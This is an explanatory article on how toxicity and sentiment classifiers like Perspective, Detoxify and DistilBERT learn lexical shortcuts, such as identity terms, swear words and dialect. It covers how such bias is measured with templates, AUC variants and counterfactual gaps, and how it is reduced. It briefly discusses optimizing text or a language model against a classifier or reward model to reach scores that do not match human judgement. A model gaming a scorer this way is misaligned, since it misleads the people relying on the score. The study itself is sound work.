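# Lexical shortcuts in toxicity and sentiment classifiers, and what happens when text is optimized against them

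## How a classifier turns a text into a toxicity or sentiment score

A toxicity classifier is a computer model that takes a text and returns a number for how rude, hateful or abusive the text would seem to readers. A sentiment classifier returns a number for how positive or negative a text is. News sites and forums use toxicity scores to pick out the comments a moderator should look at first. Businesses use sentiment scores to follow what people write about a product. Developers of language models use both kinds of score to check what their models write and sometimes to train the models.

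Engineers train a modern classifier on texts that people have already judged, adjusting the model until its scores come close to those judgements. Anything in a text that helps predict the judgement can affect the score, and a single word often predicts it rather well. Many classifiers therefore rely partly on surface cues such as swear words, names of social groups, spellings and a few strong adjectives.

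*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) described its classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia as a surrogate for crowd workers, who are paid small amounts to judge texts online. Such classifiers interest people who study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans actually want, because they are small models trained to stand in for human judgement. Researchers can optimize text against a classifier with little compute and check whether its highest scores still match human judgement. The same question applies to reward models, the much broader scoring models that developers use to train chatbots.

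### From a sentence to a number

*Behind the pipeline*, part of an online course from Hugging Face, a company that distributes openly downloadable models, follows the sentence "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life" through a sentiment classifier. The classifier is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that engineers adapted to film reviews.

A program called a tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "HuggingFace" is not in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so it becomes two tokens. Including a marker at each end, the sentence has 16 tokens. The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary ("been" is 2042). The model then turns each number into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts every vector using the others, so context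 can make the vector for "waiting" different in a complaint about a late parcel than in an expression of delight.

A last, much simpler component, the head, reduces all this to two numbers, here −1.5607 for "negative" and 1.6123 for "positive". Their difference, 3.17, is the log odds of the positive label. If p is the probability of a label, its log odds are

z = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the sigmoid function turns log odds back into a probability:

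p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Log odds can be any positive or negative number, and log odds of 0 mean a probability of one half. For the sentence about the course, log odds of 3.17 give a probability of 0.96. The course's other example, "I hate this so much!", has log odds of −7.52, which give a probability of about 0.0005.

The same edit can look quite different in log odds and in probability. Adding one unit of log odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but it raises 0.96 only to about 0.985. If a text already scores near 1, a word can therefore add a lot to the log odds and barely change the published score.

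An older and simpler design shows where the log odds come from. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a text by a weight and adds up the results. Their example is a lukewarm-to-warm film review of 66 words and punctuation marks, with weights that they made up for the purpose:

| Feature of the review | Value | Weight | Contribution |
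|---|---|---|---|
| Words from a list of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Words from a list of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Natural logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |
| Constant | | | 0.1 |

The sum is 0.833, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.70. A neural classifier such as DistilBERT also ends with a weighted sum, but it computes its own features instead of using a list written by a person.

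To act on a score, somebody has to choose a threshold. Jurafsky and Martin use 0.5, so the review counts as positive. Site operators may want more certainty before they delete a comment. Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for news sites, rejects a comment by default when its toxicity score passes 0.8. The model doesn't set the threshold, so a score that gets a comment deleted on one site may have no effect on another.

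### What the labels are

Toxicity classifiers learn mostly from the judgements of crowd workers. Wulczyn and colleagues asked crowd workers whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment. By majority vote, only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments did, which was too few for a classifier to learn from. So they added 78,126 comments that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of the block. Among these, the share was 16.9%.

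At least ten workers judged each comment, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If seven workers in ten see an attack, the comment can be labeled 1, for the majority verdict, or 0.7, for the share of workers. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both and found that training on the shares predicted even the majority verdict better. The score of a model trained on shares estimates the fraction of workers who would see an attack, rather than the probability that most of them would, which is what training on majority verdicts gives. Their classifier did about as well as the pooled opinion of three workers.

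Because these labels are so subjective, a score counts as an error only when almost any reader would say it is wrong, not when a single reader finds it too high.

Two larger collections have shaped the field since. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, released both through public contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, and describes them on its *Research* page. The first holds about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which 5,000 crowd workers rated for toxicity. The second holds about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) explains that workers could rate the Civil Comments data as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". About 8% of the 1.8 million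 comments analysed in the paper counted as toxic.

Sentiment labels come either from crowd workers or from reviewers' own star ratings. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews, divided by grammar into 215,154 phrases. Three crowd workers rated each phrase by moving a slider, and *Supervised sentiment analysis* (Potts) notes that the categories come from the slider's position. The DistilBERT classifier learned from a version of this collection with only two labels, positive and negative. In collections of reviews from the film site IMDB and from Amazon, the reviewer's star rating supplies the label. This label records the reviewer's verdict on the film or product, but not which sentences express that verdict. A five-star review may consist mostly of complaints about the delivery.

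### Perspective and Detoxify

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 as a free online service. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. The service covers 18 languages and gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, attacks on identity and a few other attributes. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical history of the service.

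Jigsaw built Perspective for conversations between people. Lucy Vasserman, who led its engineering, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to measure how toxic their models' output was and to remove harmful text from training data. Academic researchers came to depend on it too.

Jigsaw has changed the model behind the service several times. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with no fixed vocabulary. This model reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learns how to group them in blocks of one to four. Lees and colleagues chose this design partly because misspellings, emojis and deliberately disguised words cause trouble for a tokenizer with a fixed vocabulary.

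Jigsaw normalized Perspective scores against a set of comments in which half were toxic, a mixture that no real forum resembles. Hartmann and colleagues warn against taking a score of 0.8 to mean that eight in ten readers would object, because the score measures neither the severity of a comment nor the share of annotators who would call it toxic. Comparing scores is safer than interpreting a single one.

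Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen as AI has advanced, and it offers no help with moving to another tool.

The most used open alternative is Detoxify, from the content-moderation company Unitary. Its engineers noticed that nobody had published the trained models from Jigsaw's competitions, as they recount in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, and they trained their own in order to give them away. The model card, Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, lists one model for each competition:

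| Detoxify model | Competition | Comments in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| original | 2018 | Wikipedia |
| unbiased | 2019 | Civil Comments |
| multilingual | 2020 | both, with translations |

Anyone can download these models and inspect every weight, which was never possible with Perspective. But Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw collected and had labelled under Jigsaw's own definition of toxicity. Agreement between Perspective and Detoxify about a comment is therefore weaker support than agreement between two independent classifiers would be.

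### Lexical shortcuts and legitimate cues

Many words affect a score for good reason. "Excellent" is good evidence of praise, and an insult is good evidence of abuse, so a classifier that ignored such words would perform worse.

A lexical shortcut is a word, spelling or phrase that changes the score because it was correlated with a label in training, even though it does not determine the label. According to Borkan and colleagues, classifiers learn these shortcuts because machine-learning systems, unless constrained, often pick up the simplest associations that predict the labels.

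The model card for the DistilBERT classifier from the Hugging Face course, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, shows how the score for "This film was filmed in" changes with the country that completes the sentence. The probability of a positive label is 0.89 with France and 0.08 with Afghanistan, though neither version expresses an opinion of the film. Changing the country shifts the log odds by about 4.5, more than the total of 3.17 that the same model gave the sentence about waiting for a course. The model classifies 91.3% of its test sentences correctly, so good accuracy doesn't rule out this behaviour. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *Annals of AI bias*, counted 3.7 million downloads of the model in a month and reported that the names of foods also shift its score.

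A word is a shortcut when the classifier counts it even in texts where it gives readers no reason for the judgement. The same word can be a legitimate cue elsewhere, as "excellent" is in "an excellent phone" but not in "the advert promised an excellent phone". Swear words are the hard case for toxicity classifiers because they are associated with abuse, but friends also swear at each other in fun, and people swear at themselves. Unitary cautions that Detoxify will probably mark a comment containing swearing or insults as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, even if the author is joking at their own expense.

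### Three kinds of test

Researchers look for shortcuts by changing the text and seeing how the score changes. The textbook's film review is short enough to test by hand with each method.

One way to test for a shortcut is to make an edit that should not change the score. Researchers call a small, controlled edit like this a perturbation; swapping France for Afghanistan is one. Suppose an editor rewrites the film review's three phrases containing "I", "me" and "you" in the third person, so that the film sucked "everyone" in. The praise and the length stay the same, but the pronouns had contributed 1.5 to the log odds, and without them the sum falls from 0.833 to −0.667. The probability drops from 0.70 to 0.34, and the classifier, which was using pronouns as a shortcut, now labels the review negative.

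The classifier can also make the opposite mistake and fail to lower the score when an edit makes the review less positive. The review calls the cast "great". If the editor changes this to "far from great", a reader will think less of the cast, but the classifier still counts "great" as a positive word because it has no feature that registers the reversal. The log odds even rise slightly, by 0.02, because the review is now two words longer.

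Both methods require a person to specify in advance how the score should behave, and both use texts close to what someone might actually write. The remaining method searches for the inputs that score highest or lowest, whether or not they are realistic. This can be done by hand for the textbook's classifier. Repeating "great" fifty times gives log odds of about 128, a probability of practically 1, though nobody would call the result a review. For a neural classifier, a program can test thousands of token combinations, or a language model can learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to write whatever gets the best score. Such a search can find failures that never occur in ordinary comments, so it provides little evidence of how often the classifier fails in normal use.

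The methods also differ in the access they need. Testing an edit requires only two scores, one before and one after, so an outsider could do it on Perspective. Searches need far more scores. They are fastest when the researcher can use the model's weights to compute which token change would raise the score most, which is possible with Detoxify but was never possible with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, but the archive can't be used to score new sentences. After December 2026, new tests of any of these kinds will have to use other classifiers.

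## How a word becomes a shortcut during training

### The weight of a single word

In this hypothetical example, annotators marked 10,000 of 100,000 comments (10%) as toxic. An identity term (a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black") occurs in 500 of the comments, and 300 of those (60%) were marked toxic.

In a classifier that only counts words, the weight of the identity term is the log odds of toxicity among comments that contain it, minus the log odds among all comments:

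ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.1/0.9) = 0.41 + 2.20 = 2.6.

Suppose somebody then writes "My neighbour is gay", and the other words don't affect the score. Without the identity term, the comment would score 10%, the toxicity rate across all comments. The term adds 2.6 to the log odds, which raises the score to 60%.

If all you know about a comment is that it contains the identity term, 60% is the correct estimate of the chance that it is toxic. A reader who sees the whole comment can make a better estimate, but the classifier has one weight for the term and adds it whether the comment is an introduction or an insult. Logistic regression reduces this problem a little because it fits all the weights together. If most of the toxic comments with the term also contain a swear word, part of the weight shifts to the swear word, and the identity term's weight reflects only the toxicity that the other words don't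 account for.

### Why a neural classifier may still rely on the word

DistilBERT is a transformer, a type of neural network that can use context. It can learn to raise the score when the term appears next to an insult and to ignore the term in "My neighbour is gay". But it learns this distinction only if doing so reduces the error enough to matter, and in the invented collection it hardly does. The 200 harmless comments with the term make up 0.2% of the data, so a model could get all of them wrong and still be 99.8% accurate.

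Training data also rarely contains two comments that differ by one word and have opposite labels. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) explains the consequence in terms of a rule's sensitivity, which is how often small changes to the input change its answer. A rule about how words combine is usually more sensitive than a rule about which words are present. Without near-identical pairs, both rules may fit the data, and a training method that favours simple rules will tend to learn the less sensitive one.

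Sometimes a text doesn't contain the evidence needed to classify it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective scores a comment without information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before. If friends and enemies use the same words, even a perfect text classifier can only estimate how often such words are abusive.

Transformers do pick up identity terms as shortcuts. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) gives an example in which a classifier built on the language model BERT labelled a New York Times sentence as hate speech. The sentence was about ethnic hatred among Africans and contained the word "black". Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Given one toxic and one harmless comment at random, the model scored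 the toxic one higher 94% of the time. When the harmless comment mentioned Black people and the toxic one mentioned no group, the figure fell to 76%. Harmless comments about race may be angrier than average, so the identity term may not explain the whole drop.

### Is every correlated word a shortcut?

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, arguing that where meaning depends on the whole text, any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. For example, film reviews containing "amazing" are mostly positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and wouldn't judge a review by it. The correlation reflects how reviewers happen to write, so a model that uses it has learned reviewers' habits rather than how language works. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input, taken alone, carries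 any information about the label.

This gives a simple test for a dataset. Let n be the number of texts that contain a word, p̂ the share of them that have a given label, and p₀ the share to expect if the word were uninformative. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

A large z means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. With two equally common labels p₀ is 0.5; for the invented comments, 10% of which are toxic, it would be 0.1:

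| Invented word | Comments containing it | Share toxic | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity term | 500 | 60% | 37 |
| Rare surname | 5 | 60% | 3.7 |
| Common preposition | 10,000 | 12% | 6.7 |

Testing thousands of words will produce some high values by chance, so Gardner and colleagues applied a strict correction for the 28,000 words in their vocabulary. This sets the threshold at a z of about 5. The preposition exceeds it but the surname doesn't, even though the surname looks far more toxic.

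They ran the test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of words passed, and ordinary words such as "for" and "near" were among those most strongly tied to a label. They then gave a trained model single words as input. On average, the model's probability for "follows" was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most tied to that label than for the 50 words least tied to it. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the result may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

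More data of the same kind doesn't help. Gardner and colleagues model biased collection as a person who discards an example with probability r whenever the word appears with the "wrong" label. In a balanced dataset, the share of texts containing the word that have the expected label is then 1/(2 − r). Discarding a third of the counterexamples raises that share from 50% to 60%, and a larger sample only makes the skew easier to detect.

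Critics accept the arithmetic but object to treating all correlated words alike. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) imagines a set of reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, and counting words and labels cannot reveal the difference. Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show that the strict standard, which requires every word to be uninformative about the label, is unrealistic because it is met only if, among other things, writers negate exactly half of their statements.

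In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue against balancing the data until no word predicts a label, which is the remedy the strict view suggests. They construct a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, yet a model can memorize the pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs as well, then triples and so on, eventually leaves nothing to learn from. They add that readers need default meanings because most texts leave much of their context unstated.

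Identity terms fall between "pizza" and "amazing". In "My neighbour is gay" the term has no bearing on toxicity, but deleting it from a hateful sentence may leave a sentence that attacks nobody. A classifier that ignored identity terms would therefore miss some abuse. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like these, which affect the label but don't determine it alone, are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. The z-test is useful for listing the words that a model could learn to rely on from a dataset, but someone who knows the task has to decide which uses of them are shortcuts.

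### Where the skew comes from

Abuse is rare, at most about 3% of tweets by one estimate, so researchers often search for words likely to turn it up. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer examined the results in *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019). In Waseem and Hovy's widely used 2016 collection of 16,165 tweets, many of the sexist tweets are about women as football commentators, and the words most strongly associated with abuse include "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In a Twitter collection closer to a random sample, the words most strongly associated with abuse are swear words, slurs and insults.

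Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, though at most 5% were. When they removed 25 topic words from the collection, the classifier's F1 score on it fell from 80.5 to 74.7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of abusive texts that a classifier finds with the share of its abusive labels that are correct. In another keyword-based collection, almost 80% of the mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts, compared with 14% of all posts that are abusive. By the arithmetic above, that gives the word a weight of about 3.2.

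The Wikipedia comments behind Jigsaw's first competition have less of this problem, because the collectors added comments by blocked users instead of searching for topics. A classifier trained on these comments reached an F1 of 85.8 on the near-random Twitter collection, compared with 60.9 for the one trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied the labels annotators gave to tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. They estimated the probability that each tweet was in this dialect from its words. That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a collection of about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in another of about 100,000. A classifier trained on the smaller collection classified 46.3% of the inoffensive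 tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English associated with white users. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

These correlations might reflect what people wrote rather than how annotators read it, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Annotators rated whether each tweet could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 when annotators saw only the text, and 0.44 when they also saw the dialect or the author's likely race. Since the tweets were the same, the missing context accounts for at least some of the offence. But the instructions that came with this context also mentioned that certain words are usually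 less toxic when members of a minority use them, and some annotators may have followed that hint.

Correcting labels also changes the classifier. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewrite as non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. They relabelled 954 tweets this way, 12% of the African American English tweets labelled toxic. A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in African American English, down from 16.8%. The methods they tried that kept the old labels all did worse.

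**Abuse that names its targets.** Even with random sampling and perfect annotators, the data would be somewhat skewed, because people who attack a group usually name it. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, had students label 11,498 texts for toxicity and for the group concerned. The students marked 74.9% of the texts about Black people as toxic, but only 32.6% of those about Native Americans. The texts come from existing toxicity datasets, some of them machine-generated, so these percentages aren't estimates of rates across the internet. Still, a classifier trained on such data could learn quite different weights for different groups.

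### How much of the score a few words carry

The most direct way to measure a word's contribution is to hide the word and score the text again, a method called occlusion. In the invented example, hiding the identity term lowers the score from 60% to 10%, so the term contributes 2.6 to the log odds. With a transformer, the result depends on the neighbouring words, so sampling and occlusion also varies those words and averages the results. The *Reproducibility Report* (2021) on the BERT study describes both methods. Sampling and occlusion showed that BERT gave too much importance to group names such as "Muslim" and "black".

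Another approach is to measure how well a few words alone predict the label, as Zhou and colleagues did with 86,000 tweets. The presence of a swear word correlated at 0.67 with the toxic label, but the presence of an inoffensive identity term correlated at only 0.04. A classifier given only those identity terms was right 63% of the time, no better than one that always predicts "not toxic". In this dataset, swearing is therefore a much bigger source of shortcuts than group names.

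The full classifier in the same study, a large RoBERTa transformer, was 94.2% accurate on the test tweets. Yet it flagged 64.7% of the non-toxic tweets that contained swear words, compared with 10.2% of those that contained identity terms. Its F1 on tweets with swear words was 97.3, which is possible only if annotators had labeled more than 90% of them toxic. With labels like these, training does little to teach the model to separate friendly swearing from hostile swearing. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model to rely less on swear words, its false alarm rate on tweets with swear words fell to 43.7%, and its overall accuracy fell to 89.7%.

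The strength of a correlation in the data doesn't fully predict how much a model will rely on it. Zhou and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on only the easiest third of the tweets, where the correlation between swearing and toxicity rose to 0.77, but the false alarm rate on non-toxic swearing fell slightly, to 60.3%.

Several groups have reported the same overreliance on swear words in Perspective. For *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins wrote 18 harmless sentences containing swear words, and Perspective rated all of them toxic. GPT-3, given a few examples of the task, rated 83% of the sentences toxic. The researchers designed their test set to expose Perspective's weaknesses, so the result doesn't measure its error rate on ordinary comments.

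*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) had five people rate each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Among the 100 comments that Perspective overrated most, 82% contained profanity that the raters did not find toxic. Perspective scored "holy shit, you are perfect!" at 0.83, though every rater called it not at all toxic. Because these are the worst errors in a sample chosen to include many disputed comments, they are better evidence of the kind of mistake Perspective makes than of how often it makes it. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that most of the tweets Perspective scored as highly toxic were false alarms caused by innocuous profanity.

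People also base many of their judgements on single words. Atil and colleagues asked annotators to mark the part of each toxic text that made it toxic. The median marked part was one word long, and a few slurs and insults made up much of what the annotators marked. In a third of the toxic texts, though, they marked the entire sentence.

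## Identity terms scored as toxic

In 2017, the year Jigsaw launched Perspective, people tested it with plain descriptions of themselves. Fortune (2017), citing Engadget, reported that "I am a gay black woman" received a toxicity score of 87%. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, lists a score of 20% for "I am a man" (*Incident 13*). The pattern continued after the first version, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* later reported a score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% for the same sentence about a French man.

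Jigsaw had checked the annotators' labels and tested the model on held-out comments, where it did well. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page on machine learning, recounts that users still found the problem, and that a second audit traced it to the training comments that contained identity terms.

The two sentences from 2017 differ in several words, so comparing them doesn't show which word raised the score. Testing the effect of one term requires changing only that term.

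### The template test

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), working at Jigsaw, tested for identity-term bias in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They wrote sentence templates with a gap for an identity term and filled the gap with each of about 50 terms. Whichever group is named, a classifier should give a low toxicity score to a sentence saying that its members "are just like everyone else" and a high score to "I hate all" followed by the group's name. The full set has 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic.

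Dixon and colleagues tested a convolutional neural network, an older design than the transformer, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They also counted how often each term occurred in those comments. The last column below is calculated from their counts, assuming that 9.6% of comments are toxic, as in their test set. It is approximate because the published shares are rounded.

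| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied share of the term's comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

"Gay" comes out at 60%, almost the same as the invented identity term in the previous section. "Black" is barely more common in toxic comments than in others, so a simple count is little help in predicting that a classifier will wrongly treat it as a sign of toxicity.

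To summarize the results on the templates, Dixon and colleagues chose a threshold and computed the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags. They did this for all the sentences together and for each term t, and added up the differences:

false positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

If the classifier flags 10% of harmless sentences overall but 50% of those containing "gay", that term adds 0.4 to the sum. The sum is zero when the classifier errs equally often for every term. A classifier that flagged every harmless sentence would also get zero, so the sum means little without a measure of accuracy.

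The effect of a skewed score on commenters depends on how a site uses it. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site deletes high-scoring comments, this puts people who write about being gay at a disadvantage. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

### Measures that need no threshold

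Since every site picks its own threshold, Borkan and colleagues replaced the equality difference with measures based on ranking. They start from the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Here are eight invented comments with their scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
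|---|---|---|
| Mention gay people | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.95 |
| Mention no group | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.80 |

Among the comments about gay people, both toxic ones outscore both harmless ones, so the *subgroup AUC* is 1. The error appears only when these comments are compared with the rest of the data. *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the rest of the data with harmless comments about the group. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, but the harmless comment at 0.70 outscores the toxic one at 0.60, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the rest of the data with toxic comments about the group, and here it is 1.

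A low BPSN AUC with a high BNSP AUC means that mentioning the group raises scores. In the example, any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment at 0.60 also flags the harmless one at 0.70.

Borkan and colleagues added a more sensitive measure, the *negative average equality gap*. It is the probability that a harmless comment about the group scores higher than a harmless comment from the rest of the data, minus one half. In the example it is 0.5, the maximum. The gap can stay high after the BPSN AUC has recovered if harmless comments about the group no longer score above toxic comments but still score above other harmless ones.

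All of these measures compare different comments, and comments about one group may simply be harder to judge than comments about another. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, avoided this by comparing each comment with edited copies of itself. Their measure, the *counterfactual token fairness gap*, is the average change in the score when one identity term replaces another:

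gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over the edited copies x′,

where f is the classifier's score. Their unrepaired classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, a gap of 0.96 for that pair.

The measure needs no toxicity labels, but it relies on the assumption that swapping identity terms shouldn't change the score, which is sometimes wrong. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight." Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected fewer of them among harmless comments, so they gave most weight to the gap on harmless comments of at most ten tokens.

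### When "black" is a chess piece

On 28 June 2020, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess commentary channel for "harmful and dangerous" content. It restored the channel within a day and gave no specific reason. Radić suspected that talk of black against white had set off an automatic filter.

Nobody outside YouTube can check that, but *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2020) tested whether other classifiers would make such a mistake. The researchers collected 681,995 comments from five chess channels and ran two hate speech classifiers on them, one trained on tweets and one on posts from a white supremacist forum. The Twitter classifier flagged 1.25% of the comments and the forum classifier 0.43%. The researchers then read 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged. They judged 11.9% to be hateful and 82.4% to be harmless, including one that begins "White's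 attack on Black is brutal." They couldn't decide about the rest.

The 82.4% is a share of the flagged comments, not of all comments. In a smaller sample, 87% of the Twitter classifier's flags were wrong. At that rate, it wrongly flagged about 1.1% of all the chess comments, or some 7,400. Hate speech is rare in chess discussions, so most flags will be wrong even if a classifier flags few of the harmless comments. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" may have triggered the classifiers, but they didn't test this by editing the comments.

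Swapping identity terms wouldn't have uncovered this problem, because replacing "Black" with "Muslim" in a sentence about a chess attack produces either nonsense or a different meaning. Garg and colleagues list words with several meanings as one of the problems their method doesn't solve.

### Adding harmless examples

If the training data has too few harmless uses of a term, an obvious fix is to add more. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, containing the most skewed terms, as non-toxic examples. They labelled 1,000 of the passages to check this assumption, and 99.5% were non-toxic. Because toxic comments tend to be short, the researchers balanced each term separately within each range of comment lengths. They gave a control model 4,620 random passages instead, and trained every model ten times.

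| Model | Equality difference, false positives | Equality difference, false negatives | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| Control | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| Balanced | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

Balancing reduced the differences in false positives by only 29%, but with almost no loss of accuracy. The control shows that the extra text alone did not cause the reduction.

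Jigsaw used the same method in Perspective. Borkan and colleagues compared the service's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw built with balanced data. On the template sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". The 0.43 means that the first model scored a harmless sentence with "homosexual" above a toxic sentence about another group more often than not.

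The negative average equality gap, a more sensitive measure, hardly changed. For "gay", it went from 0.48 in the first version to 0.47 in the sixth. A harmless template sentence with "gay" still had a 97% chance of getting a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence with another term. Balancing had lowered these scores below those of most toxic sentences, but it had not removed the link between the word and toxicity.

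Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers mark which groups 450,000 real comments referred to. This method also captures phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that contain no term from a list. Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the templates. Balancing seems to reduce bias mostly for the terms and comment lengths it covers. The sixth version improved mainly on comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the new examples. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups.

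### Training the classifier to ignore the term

Another way to repair a classifier is to change what training rewards. Garg and colleagues compared three methods, all of which need a list of identity terms. *Blindness* replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the classifier knows that a comment mentions a group but not which one. *Augmentation* adds copies of the training comments with the terms swapped and the labels unchanged. *Counterfactual logit pairing* adds a penalty to the training loss:

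loss = ordinary loss + λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where g is the log odds of toxicity, x′ is a copy of the comment with another identity term, and λ sets how heavily the difference counts.

They trained on Wikipedia comments with a list of 35 terms and kept 12 other single-word terms for testing. The gaps in the table are for harmless comments from a different forum:

| Method | Gap, terms on the list | Gap, other terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
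|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

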